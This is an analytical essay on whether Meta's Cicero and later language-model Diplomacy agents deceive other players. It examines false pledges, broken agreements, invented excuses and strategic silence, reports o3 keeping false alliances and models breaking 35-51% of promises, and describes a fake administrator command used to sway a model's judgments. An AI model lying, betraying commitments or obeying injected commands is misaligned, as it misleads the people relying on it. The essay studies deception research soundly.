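Wongkamjan's group could count people's lies to Cicero but not Cicero's own, so readers of its games have had to judge its honesty for themselves. Meta's researchers call Cicero largely honest, while its best-known critics call it an expert liar. They disagree partly about what happened inside Cicero when it wrote certain messages, and partly about what counts as deception.

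### The charge

In *AI Deception* (2023, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed AI systems that had misled people, with Cicero as their leading example. After reading transcripts of Cicero's games, they accused it of making a commitment it never intended to keep, breaking agreements, and telling bald-faced lies.

The accusation of premeditation comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, which borders England. It then told England it would help defend against any invasion there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack.

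In the same game, Cicero agreed with England that both would leave an area empty as a demilitarized zone, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

Cicero told the bald-faced lie after its infrastructure went down for ten minutes. When a human player later asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues credit this story to Emily Dinan, a corresponding author of the Cicero paper.

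We can't tell from these selected examples how often Cicero misled people. It sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, and both French cases come from one game, which Cicero won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park's group say that repeated deception helped it win, which may be true, but nobody can tell from one game how England would have played without the pledge. In the later games that Wongkamjan's group ran, Cicero broke fewer detectable commitments than people did.

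Some press coverage exaggerated the charge that Cicero deceives other players. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Cicero gets better at deception the more people use it, but Meta's researchers had finished training Cicero before its official games, and it cannot learn from the people it plays.

### What Meta's researchers said

Brown and colleagues wrote that controlling Cicero's dialogue through its planner made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." In the same paper, they acknowledged that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Other accounts left out these qualifications. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, for example, said that Cicero does not lie.

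Park's group also object to a statement by Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers. They report him as claiming that Cicero would never intentionally backstab "by attacking its allies," but they added the quoted words, which change the claim. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Lewis more fully as saying that Cicero's messages all correspond to actions it currently plans to take, but that it sometimes changes its mind. An attack on an ally is consistent with that statement, but a message that contradicted Cicero's plan at the time would not be.

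"Backstab" was still a confusing word to choose, because players call it a stab when an ally takes one of their centers, regardless of what the ally intended beforehand.

(The critics also say that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of its data, but this is true only of the model that labeled messages with intents.)

In a Reddit discussion in December 2022, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, said Cicero does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, the champion player on the team, added that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident. He said the researchers could see that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. His testimony is useful because he had seen Cicero's internal plans, which most of its critics had not. But it is a general impression, given before the critics published their cases.

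Meta's later reply did not settle the matter either, because it defended the project's purpose rather than Cicero's honesty. A spokesperson told the Guardian, in an article reposted by FinTech Weekly, that Cicero was purely a research project and that its models were trained solely to play Diplomacy.

Park also gave a more general reason for doubt, telling Courthouse News that it seemed very suspicious for a program in the top 10% to be largely honest. This argument is weak. MetaAI_Official says the best human players lie very rarely because lying destroys trust, and Kramár's Learned Deviator, which was tuned only to win, kept more than 99% of its contracts.

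### Four ways to produce a false promise

If France promises England peace and then attacks, at least four different processes inside Cicero could have produced the same transcript. Cicero's internal logs could tell them apart:

| Explanation | What happened | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|
| Early plan | Cicero already planned to attack, and selected the promise because it would help the attack | Hostile orders behind the promise, and a value filter that favored it over franker drafts |
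| Changed plan | The promise matched Cicero's plan, but the plan later changed | Peaceful orders behind the promise, and hostile orders after a later update |
| Stock phrase | The language model wrote what people often write, about something the plan didn't cover | Planned orders that have no bearing on the promise |
| Mismatch | Cicero planned to attack, but the language model wrote a promise by mistake | Hostile orders behind the promise, and no sign that the value filter favored it |

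A transcript contains only the messages and the final orders, so researchers would also need the intent behind each message, the rejected drafts, the filters' scores and the time of each new plan to choose between these explanations.

Researchers could recover some of this by running Cicero again. Meta AI (2022) invited researchers to apply for access to its data, and the team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, said that anyone could run the released code and models on a private server. Researchers could load a game up to the moment of the promise and let Cicero continue from there a hundred times. Because Cicero picks many of its candidate orders and drafts at random, the runs would show how often each process leads to such a promise, but not which one produced it in the original game.

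In Meta's test of the filter for contradictions, about 0.9% of the messages that passed still contradicted Cicero's plan. At that rate, Cicero would have sent nearly 50 contradictory messages in the league. This estimate is rough and based on an early version of Cicero, but it suggests that anyone searching the transcripts would find plenty of apparent lies even if Cicero never selected one for its effect.

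### The pledge to defend England

Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind about England, because it made the pledge after planning the attack with Germany. That order of events rules out a sincere alliance that later went bad, but not two changes of plan. Cicero replans with every message, so within a few minutes it could easily have planned an attack after talking to Germany, switched to defense after talking to England, and switched back after hearing from Germany again, though such wavering would be strange in a person.

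The pledge may also have been a stock phrase, since Cicero promised to help *if* someone invaded and its planner doesn't produce conditional orders. If the promise concerned later turns, the filter for contradictions would not have checked it.

The language model could have learned the whole pattern from people. It was trained on games in which players plotted with one neighbor and then reassured the victim, and its input included Cicero's conversation with Germany. Intents were supposed to keep it from copying such lies, but they would have had little effect if the current orders didn't determine whether France would defend England.

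France may also have planned the deception early, in a limited sense. If France was about to attack and the pledge made England less likely to defend itself, the value filter would have scored the pledge higher than a frank message. The contradiction filter should have blocked the pledge, but it missed about a third of the contradictions in Meta's test.

Even then, Cicero could at most have selected one misleading message because of its expected effect on the current turn. Cicero has no step in which it plans a series of messages leading up to an attack, and it doesn't store an alliance, real or fake, as part of its plan. Park's group nevertheless say that it planned in advance to build a fake alliance so that England would leave itself undefended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a later survey, also describes Cicero as planning fake alliances.

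An early plan requires the same conditions as a mismatch, plus an active value filter that favored the pledge. Meta set that filter to apply only rarely, though it would be likely to apply when an attack was planned. A stock phrase or a mismatch therefore seems more likely, but the transcript isn't enough to rule out an early plan.

Cicero's logs could show whether it changed its plans or made a pledge that contradicted them. Researchers would compare the orders it planned for France when it agreed with Germany, when it wrote to England, and when it reported back to Germany. If the orders went from hostile to peaceful and back, Cicero changed its plan twice. If they were hostile throughout, the value filter's scores would show whether the filter had favored the pledge.

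### The broken agreements

The most natural explanation for why Cicero broke the demilitarized zone agreement is that its plan changed. Such an agreement is useful only if it lasts several turns, but Cicero plans its moves one turn at a time. It may have intended to leave the zone empty when it agreed. On later turns, a small gain in expected score was enough to outweigh the agreement.

Stock phrases may also have contributed. In one of the expert-written samples that guide Cicero's opening messages, Austria offers to keep Tyrolia and Bohemia as demilitarized zones with Germany. Such offers are normal in polite opening talk, and Cicero could make one without calculating whether the zone would still suit its plans two years later.

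Cicero may not yet have abandoned the agreement when it sent its proposal to Germany. It asks for whichever plausible orders would help it most, so it could have encouraged Germany to attack England while its own orders still respected the zone, which would not yet have broken its promise. The orders for France in the intent behind that message would show whether France was planning to join the attack.

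The attack on Russia also looks like a changed plan, but Cicero's explanation for it is harder to interpret. The planner provides orders without reasons, so the language model had to make one up, and Brown and colleagues list explaining complicated plans among the model's common weaknesses. Players also often excuse an attack by saying they feared a stab.

The excuse could still have been accurate. If Cicero forecast that Russia would probably attack Austria, attacking first would have been more attractive. Researchers could check this in Cicero's forecast for Russia on that turn.

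### The girlfriend on the phone

Cicero's mention of a girlfriend was almost certainly a stock phrase. Cicero's intents contain only orders, so no plan could have called for mentioning a girlfriend, and a draft that mentioned one didn't contradict any planned move. Meta's researchers had already noticed that the language model produced made-up details about its personal life, but their list of blocked words stopped only ten of 1,330 drafts sampled from Cicero's first 15 official games.

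The language model's input also includes the number of seconds since the last message. When asked after a long gap where it had been, a model trained on human conversations would tend to write what people say when they have been away. "Internet" was one of the blocked words, so a draft that blamed the absence on an internet problem would have been rejected, even though it would have been much closer to the truth.

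Park's group say that Cicero sent this message to build trust and so win the game. The message may well have helped its position, but imitation explains it without any such goal. If Cicero lied to build trust, it should do so mainly with players whose trust was valuable, whereas if it was imitating people, it should give similar excuses to everyone, including a player who was about to be eliminated. Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking the released model the same question in many positions.

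Whatever the cause, the message was false. Unlike a promise about next turn's moves, no change of plan could make it sincere.

### Silence followed by an apology

In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes a subtler pattern in which Cicero stopped writing to a player when it planned to stab them or do something else they would dislike. It sometimes also failed to answer an ally who had rejected its proposal and suggested a worse one.

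On the next turn, Cicero would often apologize to a player it was still trying to work with, saying it had not seen their message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well. Players often believed it had made an honest mistake and kept cooperating, while Cicero held on to the better position it had gained.

Zijlstra explains the silence by saying that Cicero wrote honest drafts about its plan and the filter for strategic value rejected all of them. This doesn't quite fit the design Brown and colleagues published, in which the value filter removes only three of eight drafts and so can't cause silence by itself.

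Several filters together might reject every draft when Cicero plans an attack. A friendly draft is likely to contradict the plan, and an open one is likely to reveal it. The language model may also write more nonsense about attacks, which people rarely announce. If the nonsense classifiers and the check against the plan rejected drafts independently, at their average rates in the league, the chance of rejecting eight drafts in a row would be about 2%. But if one draft in ten was acceptable when Cicero planned an attack, the chance would be 43%.

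The scheduler, which decides whether Cicero should write, could also be responsible. It has no information about a planned stab, but it learned from people when to leave a message unanswered, and people may well ignore a suggestion they dislike. That would fit Zijlstra's example of the disappointed ally. Cicero also has a rule that makes it write to players it plans to cooperate with, which would not apply to a player it was about to attack.

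Zijlstra's account is good evidence that Cicero went silent, but it may simplify the cause or describe a different version of Cicero. The logs would show whether the scheduler had triggered a message on each silent turn and, if so, which filter had rejected each draft.

The apology looks like another stock phrase. Zijlstra also suspects that Cicero picked it up from its training data, where people often say such things after not replying. It was usually false, since Cicero makes a new plan after each message it receives. (It could have been true by accident if the message came in the last few seconds of a turn, before Cicero had time to respond.)

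Cicero doesn't plan next turn's messages, so the silence and the apology need not have been parts of an early plan. Zijlstra also mentions that the apology worked less well when Cicero used it several times with the same player. A player who was carefully managing someone's trust would probably have avoided repeating it. Still, the victim got no warning and then heard a believable excuse, which is much what a skillful deceiver would want.

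### Does deception require an intention?

The traditional definition of lying is saying something you believe is false because you intend the listener to believe it. The defense of Cicero relies on a similar idea of deception:

1. Deceiving someone requires an intention to make them believe something false.
2. Cicero bases its messages on what it currently plans to do.
3. When its words and actions differ, it has changed its plan or made a mistake.
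4. Neither of these involves an intention to cause a false belief, so Cicero doesn't deceive.

The second and third steps are the weak points. Cicero's plans cover only orders, so they can't prevent false statements about other things, such as a girlfriend or a missed message. The value filter could also have favored a misleading draft because of the draft's effect on the recipient. Meta's researchers tried to prevent this with another filter, but it didn't catch everything.

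Park and colleagues start from the harm instead:

1. For managing risk, it matters whether an AI system regularly misleads people, not whether it literally has beliefs and goals.
2. A system therefore deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than truth.
3. Cicero caused false beliefs in other players.
4. These beliefs served its purpose of winning, so Cicero deceived them.

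People who want to fix the problem need to know its cause, even though England loses the same centers whether France planned the attack early or changed its plan later. A mismatch between message and plan calls for a better filter, while a changed plan calls for a planner that considers the consequences of breaking a promise.

A few transcripts are not enough to show that Cicero breaks its promises systematically, but its design provides better evidence. Cicero drops a promised move whenever another move has a slightly higher expected score, so it tends to break promises when doing so is to its advantage. This pattern is systematic even if Cicero keeps most of its promises.

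The hardest question is whether the false belief was a *means* to winning. Suppose Cicero sincerely promises England peace, in that its planned orders are peaceful. England moves its fleets away, and Cicero then finds that an attack has become more valuable. England's trust has helped Cicero, but Cicero didn't make the promise to gain that advantage. This counts as deception only under a loose reading of "means." Park's group seem to prefer that reading, since they say that a system can deceive without having the goal of producing false beliefs.

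The two tests give different results for the reported cases:

| Case | Intention to cause a false belief | Systematic tendency to cause one for gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge to defend England | Only if the value filter favored the pledge while Cicero planned to attack | Possibly, but one example can't establish a tendency |
| Broken agreements | No, if the plan changed later | Yes, on the looser reading of "means" |
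| Girlfriend on the phone | No | Unclear, because nobody has shown that Cicero invents such details more when they help it |
| Apology for a missed message | No sign of one | Probably, since Zijlstra saw it often and it preserved useful alliances |

Park's group would probably count the girlfriend example as deception too, since their examples of outcomes other than truth include imitating text as well as winning games. But under a definition this broad, a language model that repeats a common misconception would also be deceiving people, and we could no longer learn anything about strategy from the example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses a narrower definition, under which a deceptive system misrepresents information when doing so gives it some advantage. That seems to exclude a promise that matched Cicero's plan when Cicero made it. Wongkamjan and colleagues define deception as saying something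 to alter another person's belief, which, taken literally, would include telling someone the truth.

The intention test has the opposite problem, because a system that reliably misleads people could pass it as long as no single part is designed to mislead. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, argues that honesty is a property of the whole system and that many honest components can together produce deceptive actions. Cicero's silence and apology illustrate this well.

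Whether Cicero has intentions at all matters less here than whether it intended to deceive. Park's group point out that, according to functionalism, a popular theory of mind, beliefs and goals are states that play a certain role in producing behavior. By that standard, Cicero's planned orders are a reasonable candidate for intentions, but they don't establish an intention to deceive. That would require a state that made Cicero select a message because the message was misleading, and only the value filter comes close.

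### Withholding information

Silence isn't a lie, because a silent player doesn't claim anything. Diplomacy players also don't normally expect a neighbor to warn them of an attack. Withholding information is more serious when it protects a false belief that the player helped to create. If Cicero promises England peace, then changes its plan and says nothing, England continues to rely on the promise.

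Cicero has no rule for correcting an earlier promise when its plan changes. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out that Cicero can even continue the conversation without mentioning the change. This is probably the best objection to Meta's description of Cicero as honest. Each message may match the plan when Cicero sends it, but a person who behaved this way would not be known for honesty.

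Goff gave Vice a more favorable account, saying that Cicero learned on its own not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly. He also said that Cicero performed better when it was truthful, even if it told its victims that it was attacking them. If so, the surprise gained from the silence that Zijlstra describes may not have helped Cicero much, though the silence could still have avoided an argument.

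Cicero probably did not learn this discretion on its own. Meta's researchers built the value filter by hand to keep it from revealing its plans to enemies, so any intent to conceal those plans was the researchers'. The filter predicts how the recipient will respond to each draft, which requires an explicit model of the opponent, although *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as an example of a system that learned to hide information without one.

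### Did reinforcement learning teach Cicero to deceive?

Cicero's self-play had no messages, so reinforcement learning could not have rewarded it for lying. Meta's training method therefore doesn't fit Park and colleagues' description of Cicero as a case of learned deception, which groups it with systems that were trained by reinforcement learning to win games. It also doesn't fit the claim in *AI Finds A Way* that Cicero learned to exploit the negotiation phase.

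Cicero did not learn to be honest either. Whatever honesty it had came from the intents and filters the researchers designed. Goff told Vice that Cicero, like the best human players, learned that lying is a poor strategy, but it was the researchers who may have learned this, by comparing different versions of Cicero.

Cicero learned what positions are worth, and therefore when an attack is likely to benefit it, through reinforcement learning in self-play. These estimates affect which promises it breaks and which draft messages the value filter removes. The wording of its misleading messages came from records of human games.

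Gwern suggests a less direct route, in which all of Cicero's messages are honest but its value estimates could still lead it to favor statements that later make a betrayal profitable. The idea makes sense even though Gwern wrongly assumes that Meta trained the whole system together, because Cicero chooses what to ask for by its expected score. In the earlier example, France's request that Italy move its army from Piedmont to Tyrolia might score well partly because it leaves Piedmont empty, and because copies of Cicero often took advantage of such openings in self-play. France could make the request without saying anything false or currently planning to attack.

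Researchers could test this by running Cicero and the version whose value function came only from human games on the same positions, then comparing how often each attacks players who have just done what it asked. If Cicero does so more often, reinforcement learning may have taught it a form of manipulation, though not how to lie.

### The players who weren't told

The most widespread false belief in Cicero's league games was that all seven players were human. In this case the intention is clear, because Meta's researchers decided not to tell the other 82 players that they were facing a program.

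Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person and to keep players from treating a known program differently. They had some evidence for the second concern, since several players in their earlier no-press experiments said they had tried, often unsuccessfully, to identify the program so they could attack it. After Cicero had played in the league, the researchers told participants about it, asked for consent to publish their games, and offered everyone a way to contact the team.

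These are good scientific reasons, but they don't fully answer the ethical objection. People who play Diplomacy accept that opponents may lie about their moves, but that doesn't mean they agree to negotiate with a program they take for a person. Agreeing to publication afterward also doesn't amount to consent to take part.

Meta's researchers could have told players that each game included a program without saying which power it controlled, as in the no-press tournament. This would have given people a real choice about whether to play. It would also have encouraged them to spend their five-minute negotiations trying to identify the program, and it would have spoiled the test of whether Cicero could pass unnoticed. The researchers chose the cleaner experiment and did not tell players about the program.

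The researchers designed the experiment to hide that the player was a program, and an honest answer about the ten-minute absence would have revealed it. Their choice also makes it harder to blame Cicero alone for the girlfriend message.

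## General-purpose language models as Diplomacy players

Meta trained Cicero's language model on millions of Diplomacy messages. By 2024, researchers could instead use general-purpose language models, which learn from a broad range of text and can play full-press Diplomacy from written instructions, with little or no training on the game. These models put much of their view of the other players in readable text, such as a guess at Italy's aims or a note that a promise to Italy no longer suits France, but their orders don't have to follow from that text.

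### Prompts about other players' aims

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early player of this kind. Before negotiating, Richelieu prompts a model such as GPT-4 to sort the other powers into allies and enemies and to guess what each is trying to achieve. When a message arrives, the model must answer more questions, including whether the sender is lying and whether to deceive the sender in return. Richelieu also scores each player's honesty by comparing their statements with their actions, a record that Cicero did not keep.

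Richelieu improves through self-play without changing its language model. It plays all seven powers, stores the positions, plans and results, and adds the most similar past cases to its prompts in later games.

In full-press games between Richelieu and Cicero, Richelieu won outright in about 6.8% of its seats and Cicero in 6.1%. If each test had about 1,000 games, as was usual in the study, luck could explain the difference. Guan and colleagues also added Richelieu's parts to plain GPT-4 one at a time. Asking the model about the other players raised its win rate only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Then asking it to set intermediate goals raised the rate to 3.3%. Modeling other players' intentions may be of little use to a player without a plan of its own.

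Richelieu identified other players' relationships correctly about 86% of the time and their current goals about 75% of the time. But every player in that test was a Richelieu agent, so a correct answer meant only that one agent's guess matched what another wrote when asked similar questions. Similarly, DORA's forecasts were accurate because it was predicting copies of itself.

### Training a language model on piKL's choices

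In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for no-press play instead of relying on prompts. DipLLM receives the board and the last turn's orders as text, then chooses orders one unit at a time, as the human-imitating DipNet does.

Its training data came from games that DipNet played. For each position, a piKL search used DipNet as the anchor policy τ and calculated the expected score Q of various sets of orders. The training target was

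probability of orders *a* ∝ exp(Q(*a*) + β × log τ(*a*))

Here β, which the researchers set to 0.1, has the same role as the anchor strength λ.

DipLLM needs a target for each unit's order as well as for the whole set. In theory, an order's weight is the total weight of all the complete sets that contain both it and the orders already chosen. Suppose France has armies in Paris and Marseilles and three reasonable plans. Moving Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseilles has a weight of 3. Moving Marseilles to Spain has a weight of 1 if Paris moves to Burgundy and 1 if Paris holds. Paris should then move to Burgundy 4/5 of the time, and when it does, Marseilles should support it 3/4 of the time. Multiplying these gives 3/5, which is the supported attack's share of the total weight.

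Adding up the values of every possible set of orders would take too long, so Xu's group used the value of one sampled set as an approximation. Training made DipLLM more likely to choose the sampled orders, especially those with higher values.

During a game, DipLLM chooses orders without searching or separately predicting what Italy will do. The piKL search that produced its training data considered Italy's likely replies, so DipLLM can reproduce choices that account for a possible Italian attack.

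#### How little data DipLLM needed

Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM used only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. They estimated Cicero's data from its processor use because Meta had not published the exact amount. The comparison also leaves out training that DipLLM inherited from DipNet, which had learned from human games, and from the search's value function, which had its own reinforcement learning. Still, after training on 500 of the new games, DipLLM scored 6.7 percentage points more than a DipNet trained further on the same games.

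In no-press games among five programs, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. Neither used search, so Cicero was playing without its planner. In a harder test, a single DipLLM faced six Ciceros that did use search, and it won more than an equal share of games. DipLLM took 10–20% as long as Cicero to choose its orders. These results show that a language model can learn strong no-press play from piKL. They don't show whether DipLLM would coordinate well with people or negotiate as well as Cicero.

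General-purpose models available in early 2025 did much worse without this training, even though they were good at general reasoning. In another set of no-press games, DipLLM scored 60.7%, compared with 16.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% for GPT-4o.

### A harness with a private diary

Alexander Duffy of Good Start Labs and colleagues wanted to test ordinary language models without training them on the game. Their paper, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, describes a harness, meaning software that connects a model to the game. The harness turns the board into text and lists the nearest enemy units and supply centers for each unit. On each turn it then takes the models through three steps:

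1. The models write private or public messages, all at the same time. The standard test has three rounds of messages per turn.
2. Each model summarizes the negotiations for its private diary, states its plans and goals, and labels every other power Enemy, Unfriendly, Neutral, Friendly or Ally.
3. Each model reads its recent diary entries, goals and labels along with the board, then writes its orders.

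The models need the diary because they don't see the full negotiations again when they choose their orders. The diary also addresses a more general weakness. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that language models without special training often fail to keep consistent beliefs or track intentions over several rounds of Avalon, a hidden-role game, and that these problems are worse in Diplomacy.

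In the second step, the researchers prompt each model to list the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them." Every model therefore has to consider breaking its promises, even if it would not have done so unprompted. In the general instructions, they also tell each power to seek world domination and expand aggressively, so a diary entry that plans a betrayal is partly a response to the prompts. They could measure the effect of the wording about keeping agreements by removing it and replaying the same turns.

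The harness requires much less modeling of the other players. A model must give Italy a label, but it doesn't have to predict Italy's orders or consider what Italy believes about France. It may do both in its free-form reasoning, using what it learned from general text. Duffy's group wrote the categories by hand, and the language model fills them in.

Cicero based its messages on its planned orders. This harness has no such link, so a model can promise peace, write in its diary that it will attack, and then order its units to hold.

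### What an "Ally" label means

To compare the labels, Duffy's group scored them from −2 for Enemy to +2 for Ally. In three of the four models tested, messages became more aggressive as the average score fell, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.93.

The researchers also compared the labels that each pair of powers gave each other. GPT-4o gave a lower label than it received in more than 40% of its relationships, while Llama 4 Maverick gave a higher one in about 40%. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's model matched the other power's label 60–70% of the time.

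Matching labels don't prove that either player understands the other. Suppose France is about to attack Italy, which still trusts it. If each labeled the other an ally, the labels would match, but Italy would be badly mistaken. If France instead labeled Italy an enemy, the labels would differ even though France's was correct. A better test would compare Italy's label with what France does to Italy over the next few turns.

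Duffy's group tested how easily other players could change these labels. They set up a position in which all the other powers considered Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, played the other six. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator to obey Turkey succeeded about as often as the best of the other methods but changed the labels more than twice as much.

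This experiment counted any move away from "Enemy" as a success, even if Mistral-Small would still have attacked Turkey. But it does show that an opponent can interfere directly with how a language model assesses the game, because the model receives messages and instructions as the same kind of text. Unlike Cicero, Mistral-Small had no search algorithm to check whether a suggestion was worth following.

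### Scores and the effect of prompts

For the main comparison, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, another model with 24 billion parameters. Games ran until 1925 at the latest. The score was

score = last year survived + supply centers + years left before 1925, if the model won

The published scores imply that years count from 1900. Surviving to 1925 with ten centers would therefore score 35, and winning in 1915 with 18 centers would score 53. These are some of the results:

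| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better, but the results don't reliably rank the top four. All the models played the same country against the same weak opponent, Devstral-Small, so a high score may mostly reflect skill at beating that opponent. Every model in the table dates from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since.

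The researchers noticed that o3 stayed on good terms with other powers even when it had a large army. They suspected that this held it back, so they compared it with Kimi-K2 in games without messages, where o3's lead grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. That would fit their explanation, but the p-values they report imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 1.3 for the two leads, so the change could easily be chance.

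Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. Small models often ordered their units to hold, so Duffy's group wrote three increasingly aggressive sets of instructions. The last set said that holding never wins and that the models' units were "conquistadors, not castle guards." Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine of ten games with this prompt, up from three of ten. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time.

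The model's weights didn't change, so its original score of three wins in ten depended partly on how the researchers had described the game. How much prompts matter may also depend on the model. Every's *To improve LLMs coach them like athletes in an arena* recommends GPT-5 to people with time to write a good prompt, and Claude 4 to those in a hurry.

Devstral-Small gave more successful orders when its order prompt left out previous turns' orders, which it had tended to imitate. But this change may have made it harder to track other players, because past orders show who attacked or supported whom. DipNet's designers included the last turn's orders for this reason. Without this history, Devstral-Small has to rely on its diary and labels for information such as an earlier attack by Italy.

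### Broken promises and failed orders

Duffy's group measured reliability by having GPT-4o find promises in France's messages and then check them against its next orders. This covered eight games for each of four models. The overall share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2, but it depended heavily on the type of promise:

| Model | Defense or non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
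|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

*Democratizing Diplomacy* interprets this pattern as a sign that the models understand the strategic drawbacks of promises, because they break the ones that would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that promises of support are harder to carry out. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires an order that names the right unit and the right move. Between 6% and 14% of all the models' orders were invalid, and only about half of their orders to support a move succeeded. Since GPT-4o also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, some of these "betrayals" were probably mistakes.

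The definition of a promise given to GPT-4o was also broad. It included suggestions such as "Let's..." and "We should...", which a person might not regard as binding. To check GPT-4o's reliability, the researchers had it judge 50 messages at three settings, and the judgments agreed 84% of the time. This figure measures how consistent GPT-4o was, but not whether people would agree with it.

Promises not to attack are better evidence of honesty than promises of support or joint attacks, because keeping them mainly takes restraint. Kimi-K2 broke its defense and neutrality promises almost three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the gap for support and joint attacks was only a few percentage points. Kimi-K2 also promised more joint attacks, which models often fail to carry out, but with Gemini's mix of promises its overall rate of broken promises would still have been about 48%. The difference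 in reliability therefore seems real, though eight games each is a small sample.

### Do the diaries show planned betrayal?

In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In fall 1906, Kimi-K2 threatened war unless Italy moved its armies back to Trieste and Rome. In return, it offered to move its own army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. Italy did everything it was asked. In spring 1908, France sent the army in Tuscany to attack Rome.

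In its diary, Kimi-K2 wrote that the attack would disrupt Italy's southern holdings and prepare for further expansion. This shows that the attack was deliberate, but not that France had planned it when it made the offer. The quoted entry doesn't mention the agreement. France might have asked for Tuscany to prepare an invasion, or it might have seen the opportunity only a year later. Kimi-K2's diary from fall 1906 could help settle this, because the harness had prompted it to say whether it meant to keep its agreements.

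Even a diary entry that records a plan to attack might not show that a model lied when it promised peace. The harness prompts the models for this summary after they have exchanged messages, so a model could have made the promise sincerely and then changed its mind. Researchers would need a plan written before the message to show that it was lying. The paper's broken-promise rates can't show this either, because GPT-4o compared messages with orders and didn't use the diaries.

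Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Agents Lie*, separated these stages in six simpler games, each lasting ten rounds. Each model wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. In one of the games, El Farol, going to a bar is worthwhile only if it isn't crowded. When GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick broke their announcements in that game, they had already planned to do so more than 96% of the time. However, the same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. The models also disagreed about whether announcements were commitments, which affected their scores throughout the ten rounds. The study didn't measure how often Diplomacy promises are lies, but the same three steps would work in Duffy's harness.

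A model reads its diary before choosing its orders, so the diary can affect what it does. But a model could also write a plan and then ignore it. Duffy's group built a tool for replaying a single turn dozens of times under different conditions, which would be a good way to test whether the diary affects the orders. They could change an entry from "I will keep my agreement with Italy" to "I will not keep it," keep everything else the same, and see how often the orders changed.

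#### Does Kimi-K2 recognize a stronger opponent?

Kimi-K2 behaved very differently in a game where it played Turkey and o3 played Russia. When o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, Kimi-K2 gave up the city, although it could still have defended itself. o3 kept attacking. By fall 1905, Kimi-K2 was about to lose its last center, and it agreed to disband its remaining unit and gave o3 information about Italy's plans.

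Duffy's group suggest that Kimi-K2 assesses its opponents' strength and adapts to them, but say the mechanism is unclear. The two games differ in too many ways to tell whether it does. Kimi-K2 was a dominant France in one and a threatened Turkey in the other, and o3 may have written more persuasive threats than Devstral-Small could. The researchers could give Kimi-K2 the same Turkish position and Russian demand many times, changing only what it had seen of Russia's skill. If it surrendered more often to a Russia that had played well, that would be evidence that it models its opponents.

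### Deceptive o3 and peaceful Claude

Duffy had introduced an earlier version of these games in June 2025 at Every, a media and software company. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, and models could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. Every (2025) reports that o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns. In one game, o3 organized a coalition against Germany while secretly protecting Germany from elimination, then won. Anthropic's Claude models kept choosing peace even when it meant certain defeat.

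Every ran dozens of games, but these accounts describe only the most striking moments. They don't give the share of promises that o3 or Claude broke, and Duffy's later measurements of promises covered neither model. In the later paper, most models labeled other powers more negatively as their own territory grew, but Claude Opus 4 did not, which fits the description of Claude in these accounts.

According to the article's subtitle, the best models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray" other players. Since the harness doesn't retrain the models during a game, o3 must have had most of this ability before the game began. The rest came from its prompts and the information it received about the game in progress. A successful lie in one game did not change how o3 behaved in the next.

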